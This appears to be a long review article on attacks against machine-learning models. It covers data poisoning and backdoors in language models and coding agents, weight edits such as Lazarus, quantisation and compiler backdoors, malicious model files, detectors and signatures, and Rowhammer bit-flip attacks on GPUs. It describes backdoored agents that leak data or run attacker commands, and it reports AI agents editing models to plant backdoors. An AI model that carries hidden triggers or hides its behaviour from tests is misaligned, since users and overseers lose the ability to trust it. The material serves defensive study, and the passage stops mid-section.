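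To score the attack, they compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise at the end of training was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had seen over 20 times as much clean text.

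Clean text may dilute the poison so little because, as in the network with the extra hidden unit, training on documents without the trigger barely changes what the model does when the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example. In a smaller experiment, packing many poisoned samples into the same batches made the attack less efficient, so the number of training steps that include poison may matter as well as the number of poisoned samples.

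They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. This time the planted behaviour was harmful: Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with dangerous requests that came with a trigger, while refusing those that didn't. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the result was similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

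The study doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial chatbot. The models poisoned in pretraining didn't go through the safety training that comes before release, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it as inconclusive. More complex behaviour, such as an agent that takes harmful actions only in certain situations, might require more poisoned data. The largest model was also small by commercial standards, though some evidence suggests that greater size would not protect a model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

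The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may not always be constant. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a research post about poison that gives a model a hidden liking for some person or institution, reports that success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, though this could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples had already produced the full effect. The two results also concern different kinds of poison, and a diffuse attitude may well behave differently from a fixed response to a rare phrase.

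Some people want to poison web data as a protest. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn false associations. Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, urges website owners to feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers. The 250-document result supports such campaigns less than it may seem to, because those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Corrupted text with no common pattern is more like random noise, which large networks tolerate very well, according to Carlini and colleagues.

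### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data made little difference to whether poisoning worked. A year later, in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made the poisoning work.

The main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. After training on them, a fresh copy of the model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A new copy trained on the combined set answered in German 72.0% of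 the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

More training does not explain the change, because the same 5,000 lists had no effect when the student trained on them for as many steps as the largest mixture required. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, the model predicts "answer in German" by adding two weights, a for the task of continuing lists and b for the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both features, so training on these examples requires only that a + b = 1. A pressure towards small weights determines how this total is divided, and in their account it favours the task. Clean examples have the task but no German answer, so they require a = 0, which forces b up to 1. A later request for a short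 story mentions Michael but involves no lists, so the prediction depends only on b.

The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues made 600 training examples from 208 obsolete bird names by varying the wording of the requests, again with Michael as the trigger. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. In a handwritten-digit classifier, adding correctly labelled digits without the trigger raised the trigger's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

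One experiment used inoculation prompting, a safety technique in which developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour paired with an instruction that asks for it, hoping that the model will behave badly only when told to. After training on only such examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given that instruction, about the same as before training. When the examples made up 20% of the training data and the rest was clean, the rate was 15.7%.

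The clean data has to resemble the poison, since unrelated instruction data doesn't produce the effect on its own. The language models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one of them learned German from poisoned lists alone when given enough of them. Even so, the experiments show that a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch by itself and sees nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch is safe to mix with other data.

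### Poisoned records of agents at work

Agents, which are language models that operate software, often learn from traces. A trace is a record of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. Developers commonly run a strong "teacher" model on websites or tools, save its traces and fine-tune a cheaper model on them. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when some of the traces are poisoned. The planted behaviour was to send the user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared.

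Very few poisoned traces were needed when they were added directly to the training data. In a test on customer-service tasks with 4,000 clean samples, 40 poisoned samples had no effect, but the attack worked about 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. For web browsing, with 45,000 clean samples, the threshold was about 225 poisoned samples, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. The poisoned agents completed their tasks about as well as clean ones, so a developer who measured only task completion would have seen no problem.

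An attacker can also poison the traces without touching the dataset, by planting instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher will use. If the teacher follows them, its mistake becomes a training example for the student. (Planted text that works only while a model is reading it is prompt injection, a separate kind of attack.) Before this training, the student models followed the planted instructions 17% of the time in customer service and 41% of the time on the web. Afterwards, they followed them 100% and 91.65% of the time. The result shows that poisoned traces can make a model much more likely to follow a particular injection. This is weaker than a fully hidden backdoor, because the trigger was the planted instruction itself.

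### Finding the poison or training it away

Checking where data came from is the most direct defence against altered web pages. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six image datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Anyone downloading the pictures can then reject those that differ from the original. This also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize and recompress them. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of the pictures, but an attacker can design a poison image to match them.

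For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking snapshots in random order or holding each one back for a day while editors correct it. They estimated that a one-day delay would raise the share of bad edits caught in time from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy helps much with a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original and no editors. A hash only shows whether a file has changed, so it can't expose a document that was poisoned from the start.

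Filtering checks the content of the data instead. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guard models, which are language models trained to spot unsafe text, over their poisoned traces. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned samples. One flagged 51.8% of the harmless customer-service data because the data contained addresses and card numbers. AprielGuard had the best result, finding 69.3% of the web traces that contained planted instructions, with no false alarms. It still missed more than 370 of these traces, and the backdoor had begun to work at 225.

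A filter could be even weaker against an attacker who can test poisoned data on it, because they might keep rewriting the data until it passed and still had the intended effect. This would presumably be harder for an outsider without access to the filter.

Other defences look for outliers in the hidden layers. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each training image with its nearest neighbours in feature space and looks for labels that don't match. A poison frog stands out because its nearest neighbours are aeroplanes. The test relies on clean examples outnumbering poisoned ones in that neighbourhood, so an attacker could defeat it by planting enough frogs around one aeroplane. It also needs class labels, which most language-model training data lacks.

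Boisvert and colleagues tried a different activation test, Watch the Weights, on models that already had a backdoor. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags any input whose hidden activations align with those directions to a degree outside the range seen in clean data. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. The clean data used to set the range differed too much from the tasks being tested.

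The remaining option is to retrain on clean data, which has had widely varying results. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of their backdoored American road-sign network and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on normal signs, slightly better than one built from a clean network, but only 61.6% when the trigger was present. Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned customer-service agents on up to 5,000 clean samples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. Their web agents leaked data every time, even after training on a clean version of the original dataset. However, those agents had started from data that was 25% or 50% poison, and a backdoor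 planted with less poison may be easier to remove.

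## Tampering with a finished model before it runs, from 2018

An attacker who poisons the training data has to rely on training to turn the planted examples into the intended behaviour. Someone who can write to the finished model's file can change the weights directly, test the result and change them again. Clean training data offers no protection against this. Kissner counts backdooring among the attacks that are simpler than adversarial examples.

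A model often passes through several hands before anyone uses it. The developer saves a checkpoint and may upload it to a public repository such as Hugging Face. Other people download it, fine-tune it for a task or compress it by storing each weight in fewer bits, and upload their own versions. In the Microsoft paper *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out that people who run open-source agents on their own machines often use one of these copies rather than the original release.

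| Step | What it produces | What an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the checkpoint | A file of weights and a description of the layers | Single weights or the layout of the network, if the attacker works for the developer |
| Public repository | A copy that anyone can download | The whole model, by uploading an altered copy under a trustworthy name |
| Fine-tuning | Adapted weights | The model's behaviour, by training in a trigger |
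| Compression | Weights with fewer bits | The compressed model's behaviour, by preparing the checkpoint in advance |
| Compiling and loading | A program running on the user's machine | The compiler's output, or ordinary program code inside the file |

### Changing a few units by hand

Early attacks on finished networks often involved some retraining. Zeng and colleagues describe one from 2018 in which the attacker finds an input pattern that activates chosen neurons, then retrains those neurons to recognise it. Another attack from that year hides instructions in the least significant bits of the weights, where they barely affect the arithmetic. This works only if the company running the model also supplies software that extracts and runs the instructions.

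Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, need neither retraining nor special software. They consider an owner who keeps a secret set of test inputs and regularly checks that the model still gives the same outputs. A stealth attack succeeds if the output changes by at most ε on every test input, and by at least Δ on one trigger input that the attacker has chosen. To achieve this, the attacker adds a single term to one of the scores:

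A(φ) = D · ReLU(w·φ − b)

Here φ is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a threshold and D sets the strength. This is just one more hidden unit, which outputs zero until w·φ exceeds b.

In the small network with two hidden units, suppose the attacker wants the input (1.0, 0) to give the answer B. This input produces the hidden state (1.0, 0.5), and the network gives A a probability of 0.92. The attacker adds the unit h3 = ReLU(h1 − 0.8) and connects it to zB with a weight of 20. For this input, h3 is 0.2, so zB rises from 0 to 4 and B gets a probability of 0.82. The scores do not change for the inputs (1.0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.0), or for any other input with h1 below 0.8.

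With only two hidden units, a careful owner might well test an input with h1 above 0.8, but with more units this becomes very unlikely. If hidden states filled a disc evenly, about 5% of them would lie beyond a straight cut at 80% of its radius. If they filled a 100-dimensional ball evenly, less than one part in 10²² would lie beyond the same cut. If the attacker picks the direction of the cut at random, a test set of ordinary size will almost certainly contain no input whose hidden state lies beyond the cut.

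The theorems assume that the hidden states of all the test inputs lie within a ball whose radius the attacker knows, although a generous overestimate will do. They also assume that the attacker can find a real input whose hidden state is close to a chosen point on a sphere. This isn't always possible in a ReLU network, where many hidden values may be stuck at zero, so Tyukin and colleagues show how to restrict the attack to a smaller set of directions that inputs can reach. A 2020 version of the theory could not guarantee a success probability above 1 − M/2ⁿ for M test inputs and n dimensions. With 10,000 inputs and ten dimensions, that limit is negative, so the theory guarantees nothing. The 2023 version can guarantee a probability as close to 1 as the attacker likes in any number of dimensions, but only if the attacker can get a hidden state arbitrarily close to the chosen point.

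The attacker can also overwrite an existing neuron instead of adding one, which leaves the network's size unchanged. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this weakness to over-parameterisation, where large networks have more units than they need. Their result applies to an owner who checks outputs on a fixed test set, but comparing the weights with a trusted copy would reveal the change at once.

### Seven neurons in a coding agent

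An attacker gains far more by controlling an agent than by getting one image mislabeled. Lazarus, a method from Zeng and colleagues, plants a command in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons in the last MLP of its language model.

The attackers first look for dormant neurons, which can be switched off with almost no effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text. They assign one to each token of the command and change its weights so that it fires only when the trigger and the earlier tokens of the command are present. When a neuron fires, it adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of its assigned token. The neurons therefore fire one after another, and the model writes out the command. A few tokens can do serious harm, because a short command can download and run a much longer program.

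In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, using 23 recorded agent sessions to set the weights. The edited model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of those that didn't. The attack was harder in Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons worked in 51.0% of sessions with 23 recordings and 83.7% with 2,393. The researchers checked the models' predictions against recorded sessions, using a harmless command, so these figures do not measure how often a freely running agent would carry out a complete attack.

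The mathematical guarantee resembles the one for stealth attacks. It requires a flat boundary between the hidden states that should trigger each neuron and all other hidden states. To test whether this requirement is realistic, Zeng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states entering the last MLP. The classifiers could often recognise a trigger in tasks that were not in their training data.

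Ordinary benchmarks showed little sign of the edit. On the 2026 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the clean Qwen model solved 65.8% on a single attempt, and the two edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the clean model completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. Each task was attempted only once, so that gap could be due to chance.

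An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, found the core idea in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out the whole attack. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to edit vision-language models so that a faint pattern in an image would produce a chosen answer, and described the work to the agents as a harmless weight-editing task. The agents were not allowed to train the models or compute gradients. On three models that screen images for unsafe content, the pattern made the edited versions pass 93 to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 256. The smallest edit changed 0.0003% of a model's weights, and editing each model cost less than $30 in agent fees. Mythos's safety filter stopped one of the six runs on these models.

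Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen the Lazarus technique in use.

### Retraining a downloaded model

An attacker can avoid choosing neurons by fine-tuning a downloaded model on a few examples, then publish the result. *BadSeek* (2025), a demonstration model based on Qwen2.5, inserts malicious code when the developer's instructions meet certain conditions. Its creator retrained only the first transformer block, using fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security researcher put a backdoor into five open-weight models using a LoRA adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a model. The models behaved normally on every other task tested, but inserted the planted code every time someone asked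 them to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, did something similar for under $100. It took about an hour, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) and TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). The backdoor could run code from a remote attacker. *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a summary by the security-news aggregator ThreatCluster, reports that ten malicious training examples were used. The cost is quite believable, given how little computing BadSeek needed. The figure of ten is less certain, and a backdoor that works on examples like those in its training data may fail on other inputs.

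Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured that difference in *Kerkoporta* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as a file. One command deleted the user's working files, one leaked everything the user later typed at the command line, and one gave the attacker remote access. They then tested the models on tasks like those in training and on five unfamiliar software projects.

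In one series of tests, the backdoor never worked on the unfamiliar projects when the number of poisoned examples was 10% or less of the number of clean ones, although it sometimes worked on familiar tasks. At 25%, across all three commands, it worked on the unfamiliar projects 33 to 63% of the time, and at 50% it worked 84 to 95% of the time. This is far more poison than the fixed few hundred documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model write gibberish. But the attacker here controls the whole fine-tuning set, so using a lot of poison is easy.

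The backdoor also depended on the model's written reasoning. In the poisoned examples, this reasoning started with a remark that the trigger was present. When the researchers removed these remarks, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar projects dropped from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0% for the larger one. Monitoring an agent's reasoning might therefore catch this version of the attack, at least in models of these sizes.

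The poisoned fine-tuning made both models worse at normal coding, so Syros and colleagues followed it with a short period of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. On one benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 31.0% before the attack, 24.1% after poisoning and 35.6% after reinforcement learning, so a user comparing scores would have preferred the poisoned model to the clean one. Its backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time. The 9-billion-parameter model fell from 54.3% to 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and stayed there after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute much of that gap to tasks that ran out of time.

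The poisoned models had learned their behaviour in Claude Code, one of several programs that connect a model to a computer's tools. The backdoor worked in 97.0% of trials there with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger. In Codex CLI, a rival program with different tools, it worked in 37.3% of trials with the smaller model and 63.0% with the larger.

Three of the researchers also contributed to *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post from November 12. It warns companies that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

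### Backdoors in the architecture, the compiler or the rounding

Retraining a network from scratch on trusted data can remove a backdoor in the weights, but not one in the architecture. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They added a path from the input to the output that detects a pattern using fixed operations, with no trained weights of its own, so the backdoor survived complete retraining. Its weakness is that the extra path is in the network's published description, where a reader can find it.

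A compiler can add such a path later. It translates the network into efficient instructions for a particular chip, and few people read its output. *ImpNet*, by Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, also from 2022, inserted a backdoor at this stage, so it was absent from the training data, the architecture and the original weights. In 2025 Chen, Peng and colleagues showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* that the compiler doesn't have to be malicious. Compilers reorder arithmetic to save time, which slightly changes how the results are rounded, and an attacker can prepare a model in which those differences switch on a backdoor.

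Quantisation, the usual way to compress a model, gives the attacker much larger rounding differences to work with. It replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of allowed values. Suppose three identical hidden units feed one score with weights of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, so that their contributions cancel. Rounded to whole numbers, the weights become 1, 0 and 0, and the first unit now adds its full value to the score.

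*Exploiting LLM Quantization*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues in 2024, applied this principle to language models. Many full-precision weights round to the same compressed value. The attacker can therefore start with a misbehaving model and retrain it to behave well, while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to its original compressed value. The published checkpoint passes its tests, and the user unknowingly restores the bad behaviour by compressing it. A 2025 follow-up, *Mind the Gap*, attacked the more complicated rounding used by GGUF, a popular format for running models on home computers. Compressing the tampered models raised the rate of insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points. Testing the compressed model that will run is a sensible precaution, although it would still miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

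### Files that attack the computer

Some malicious model files contain an ordinary computer virus or remote-control program, though the network inside may work perfectly. Attackers usually exploit pickle, a format for saving data from the programming language Python. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions while opening the file, so the damage happens before the model has received an input. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* distinguishes this risk from a backdoor in the weights and compares it to any other malware.

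*Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a case study from the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, describes a researcher who controlled a Hugging Face account to which a company's employees uploaded private models. The researcher added a "Lambda" layer, which can contain any program code, to one of the models, used it to hide a remote-control tool, and put the model back. Although the code was in a layer, it targeted the computer rather than the network's answers.

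The security firm JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on the site and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That count includes files that merely use risky functions, so most of the issues should not be read as attacks. Scanners also miss some real attacks. In February 2025 ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were deliberately broken. The site's scanner did not flag them, and the malicious code ran before the computer reached the broken part.

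The safetensors format largely removes this problem by storing only the weights and a short description of them. It does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because an altered weight is still a valid number.

### Undetectable backdoors and the detectors of 2026

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. The paper gives two main constructions, each based on a different assumption.

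One backdoor relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden check to a model so that it changes its answer when fine details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of the input. Someone who can only query the model cannot find an input that reveals the backdoor unless they can forge a signature. This method works with any classifier, but someone who reads the model's internals might notice the added check.

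The other construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It covers a simple kind of network in which the developer draws the hidden weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker instead draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can solve. The paper gives a similar result for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. It does not prove the same for ordinary deep networks trained end to end.

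The proofs rule out a detector that catches every possible backdoor, but they don't establish how well detectors work on the backdoors people actually make. Lazarus was fairly easy to find. An edited neuron usually needs abnormally large weights to override what the model would otherwise output. Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five measurements of the neurons in the last MLP, such as the size of their weights and how closely they point towards a single token. Without a clean copy for comparison, it caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

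The researchers also gave two AI systems 114 edited and 103 clean models, one at a time, and asked each system whether someone had tampered with the model.

| Auditor | Edited models it caught | Edited models it called clean | Clean models it wrongly flagged | Clean models it called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

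The remaining cases ended without a verdict. GPT-6 Astra never classified a model as clean, so it could report tampering but not rule it out. Dabholkar and colleagues got a better result with an agent that inspected the weights of their vision-language models. It flagged every altered model and no unaltered ones, but the team had attacked only five different models.

False alarms would be a serious problem for a public repository. If one model in a thousand had a Lazarus backdoor, the five-measurement detector would flag about 91 altered models and 9,700 clean ones for every 100,000 scanned, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. All 114 edited models were variants of three originals, made by the same method the detector was trained to find. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a less conspicuous edit. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*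 (2026) describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. That is fair for these edits but would be too optimistic as a general rule.

Comparing a model with its stated base model is probably more reliable. Zeng and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning and compression change many weights slightly, whereas their edit changes a few weights by a lot. This comparison would be less useful against Kerkoporta or BadSeek, which used ordinary fine-tuning.

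### What a signature proves

To sign a model, its publisher computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. A user with the matching public key can then check that the files are exactly the ones the holder of the secret key signed. This check would expose an altered copy of a well-known model if the user knows whose signature to expect.

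A valid signature does not show that a model is safe. If an employee edits seven neurons before the company signs the file, the signature will still be valid. So will the signature of an attacker who publishes a poisoned model under their own name. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash, so the original signature no longer covers the result. Whoever made the change has to sign the new version and record which model it came from. Zeng and colleagues recommend manifests that document this history, and name two existing schemes, AIBOM and C2PA.

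Semgrep, the company Paxton-Fear works for, argued that buyers need provenance and independent checks because nobody can properly inspect model weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees about provenance but sees the problem as one of integrity. It calls for verified records of a model's origins, protection against tampering, and training that others can reproduce. Reproducing the training would be the strongest of these checks because it could expose a change made before signing, but for a large model it would cost roughly as much as the original training.

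Zeng and colleagues also advise users to keep passwords and important files out of an agent's reach and to require approval before it takes consequential actions, because a model can pass every check and still have a trigger that nobody tested. They recommend checking a model's integrity again after delivery. A signature covers the file on the disk, but the weights can still change once the computer has loaded them into memory.

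## Flipping bits of the weights in memory, from 2019

While a model runs, its weights are stored in memory chips as ones and zeros. Another program on the same hardware may be able to flip a few of those bits even though it has no permission to write there. The harm a flipped bit does depends mainly on its position in the number that encodes the weight.

### One bit in a 16-bit weight

Many networks store each weight in a 16-bit floating-point format called FP16. One bit gives the sign, five bits hold an exponent E, and ten bits hold a fraction M. For ordinary numbers, the value is

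(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

The number 0.5 has M = 0 and E = 14, which is 01110 in binary. Turning on the top exponent bit changes E to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2¹⁵ = 32,768, a much larger change than flipping any other bit would cause.

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00195 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
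| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |

Nearly all the weights in a typical trained network are between −2 and 2, where the top exponent bit is off. Turning that bit on usually multiplies the weight by 65,536.

Suppose this happens in the small network with two inputs and two hidden units, to the 0.5 that links x1 to h2:

h2 = ReLU(32,768·x1 + x2)

For the input (1.0, 0.5), h1 is still 0.5, but h2 rises from 1.0 to 32,768.5. The scores become 32,769.5 for A and 65,536.5 for B, so the network now picks B with near certainty, whereas A used to score higher. Because score B includes h2 twice and score A includes it only once, B scores higher for any positive x1, unless x2 is negative and its magnitude is more than about 8,000 times that of x1.

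The largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504, so a machine that did all its sums in FP16 would turn B's score into infinity. In the example, the hardware stores weights in 16 bits but adds up the products in a format with more bits, as is common.

Networks with weights compressed to 8-bit whole numbers are less fragile. Flipping the top bit of such a weight moves it by 128 of the 256 available steps, which is a large error but far smaller than a 65,536-fold increase.

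### The 2019 search for damaging bits

Two research teams simulated such flips in 2019 by editing weights in software. One team (Hong, Frigo and colleagues) reported in *Terminal Brain Damage* that turning on the top exponent bit of a single weight could cut a network's accuracy by up to 99%. Almost half the weights were vulnerable to this kind of damage.

*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), by Rakin, He and Fan, describes an attack on compressed networks, where the attacker needs several flips and has to choose them well. Their method, progressive bit search, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to pick the bits in each layer whose flips should raise the loss most. It tries those flips and records the result for each layer, then keeps the most damaging flip across all layers and repeats the search on the altered network.

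Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million lowered the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A random flip usually changes a minor bit of one weight among millions, and the effects of different flips partly cancel out. The chosen flips all raise the loss, as the pixel changes in an adversarial image do.

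Enough random flips can still be disastrous. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) simulated them in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, by flipping three in every 10,000 bits. The model's perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 runs, but it rose above 100 in 26 runs and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers then looked for the cause and found individual bits that could produce such a failure alone.

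The attacker normally runs the search on an offline copy of the model and records the positions of the best bits to flip, as *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes. This is easy with open-weight models. *Invisible Hands* also proposes a way to steer language models without knowing their gradients, training data or weights.

### Rowhammer

An attacker has to make these flips in a real memory chip. Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells form rows. The chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it, and each opening slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. Charge also leaks away by itself, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby may lose so much charge that its bit changes.

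This effect, first described in 2014, is called Rowhammer. Ordinary access permissions do not stop it, because the program only has to read its own memory. Newer chips track the rows that programs open most often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. But the tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers can overwhelm it by opening many decoy rows as well.

Rowhammer gives an attacker much less freedom than editing a file does. Weak cells are at fixed places in the chip, and each usually flips in only one direction. The attacker has to find a suitable cell and then get the victim's software to store the right weight there.

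*DeepHammer* (2020), by Yao, Rakin and Fan, builds these limits into the search, so it selects only flips that the hardware can produce. It first maps the weak cells of the victim's memory. It then keeps a damaging bit in the model only if a cell at the matching position flips in the right direction.

### GPUHammer

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also offer, and found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested. Each flip needed at least about 12,300 openings of a nearby row between refreshes.

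In this attack, the attacker and the victim shared the card and took turns running programs on it, with the card's error correction switched off. The attacker reserved a large part of the memory, found the weak cells and released a piece that contained one. The victim's model then loaded into that piece, because a popular memory manager for machine learning immediately reuses memory that a program has released.

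The victim ran five well-known image classifiers with FP16 weights. For each model, the researchers made 50 attempts, each flipping one bit, and moved the model in memory every time so that the flip hit a different weight. The models' original accuracies ranged from 56.7% to 80.3%, and the worst attempt on each reduced accuracy to about 0.1%. The average relative loss of accuracy was already above 99% after eight attempts, so the attack did not require much luck.

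The damage depended on the position of the weak cell. The researchers tried four of their eight flips. Two hit the top exponent bit and ruined every model, while the other two hit the fraction and made almost no difference. In models with 32-bit weights, none of the flips reached the top exponent bit, so they did little damage.

TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that in July 2025 NVIDIA advised turning on error correction. With error correction on, the A6000 stores extra check bits that let it repair any single wrong bit in a small block of data. Lin and colleagues found that this slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. In 2026, two cloud providers were still renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default.

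### GPUBreach: from one flip to the whole computer

In April 2026, the same University of Toronto group published a more powerful attack, which also needed error correction to be off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacked the card's page tables instead of the victim's weights. A page table maps each of a program's addresses to a physical location in memory and prevents one program from accessing another's data.

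The attacker flips a bit in an entry of their own page table so that the entry points to another page table. They can then edit that table to gain access to any part of the card's memory, so they no longer need a weak cell under each weight they want to change. The researchers used this access to copy a language model's weights and to recover secret keys in 44 of 1,000 runs of an encryption program.

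They also sabotaged the five image classifiers without changing any weights. They replaced one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for multiplying matrices, and accuracy fell from 57–80% to about 0.1% in every model. Running times changed by less than 7%. Users cannot normally inspect the program code on the card, and checking the weights would not reveal the sabotage.

Finally, the attackers used the graphics card to corrupt NVIDIA's driver software in the computer's main memory, which gave them root access (full administrative control). The attack worked even with the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, turned on. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* notes that consumer cards without error correction have no protection against the attack.

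### GPUThor: getting past error correction

Error correction on these cards adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It repairs one wrong bit and detects two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else, and the hardware then changes a correct bit. This did not matter while flips were rare, because two or three almost never fell in the same 16 bytes.

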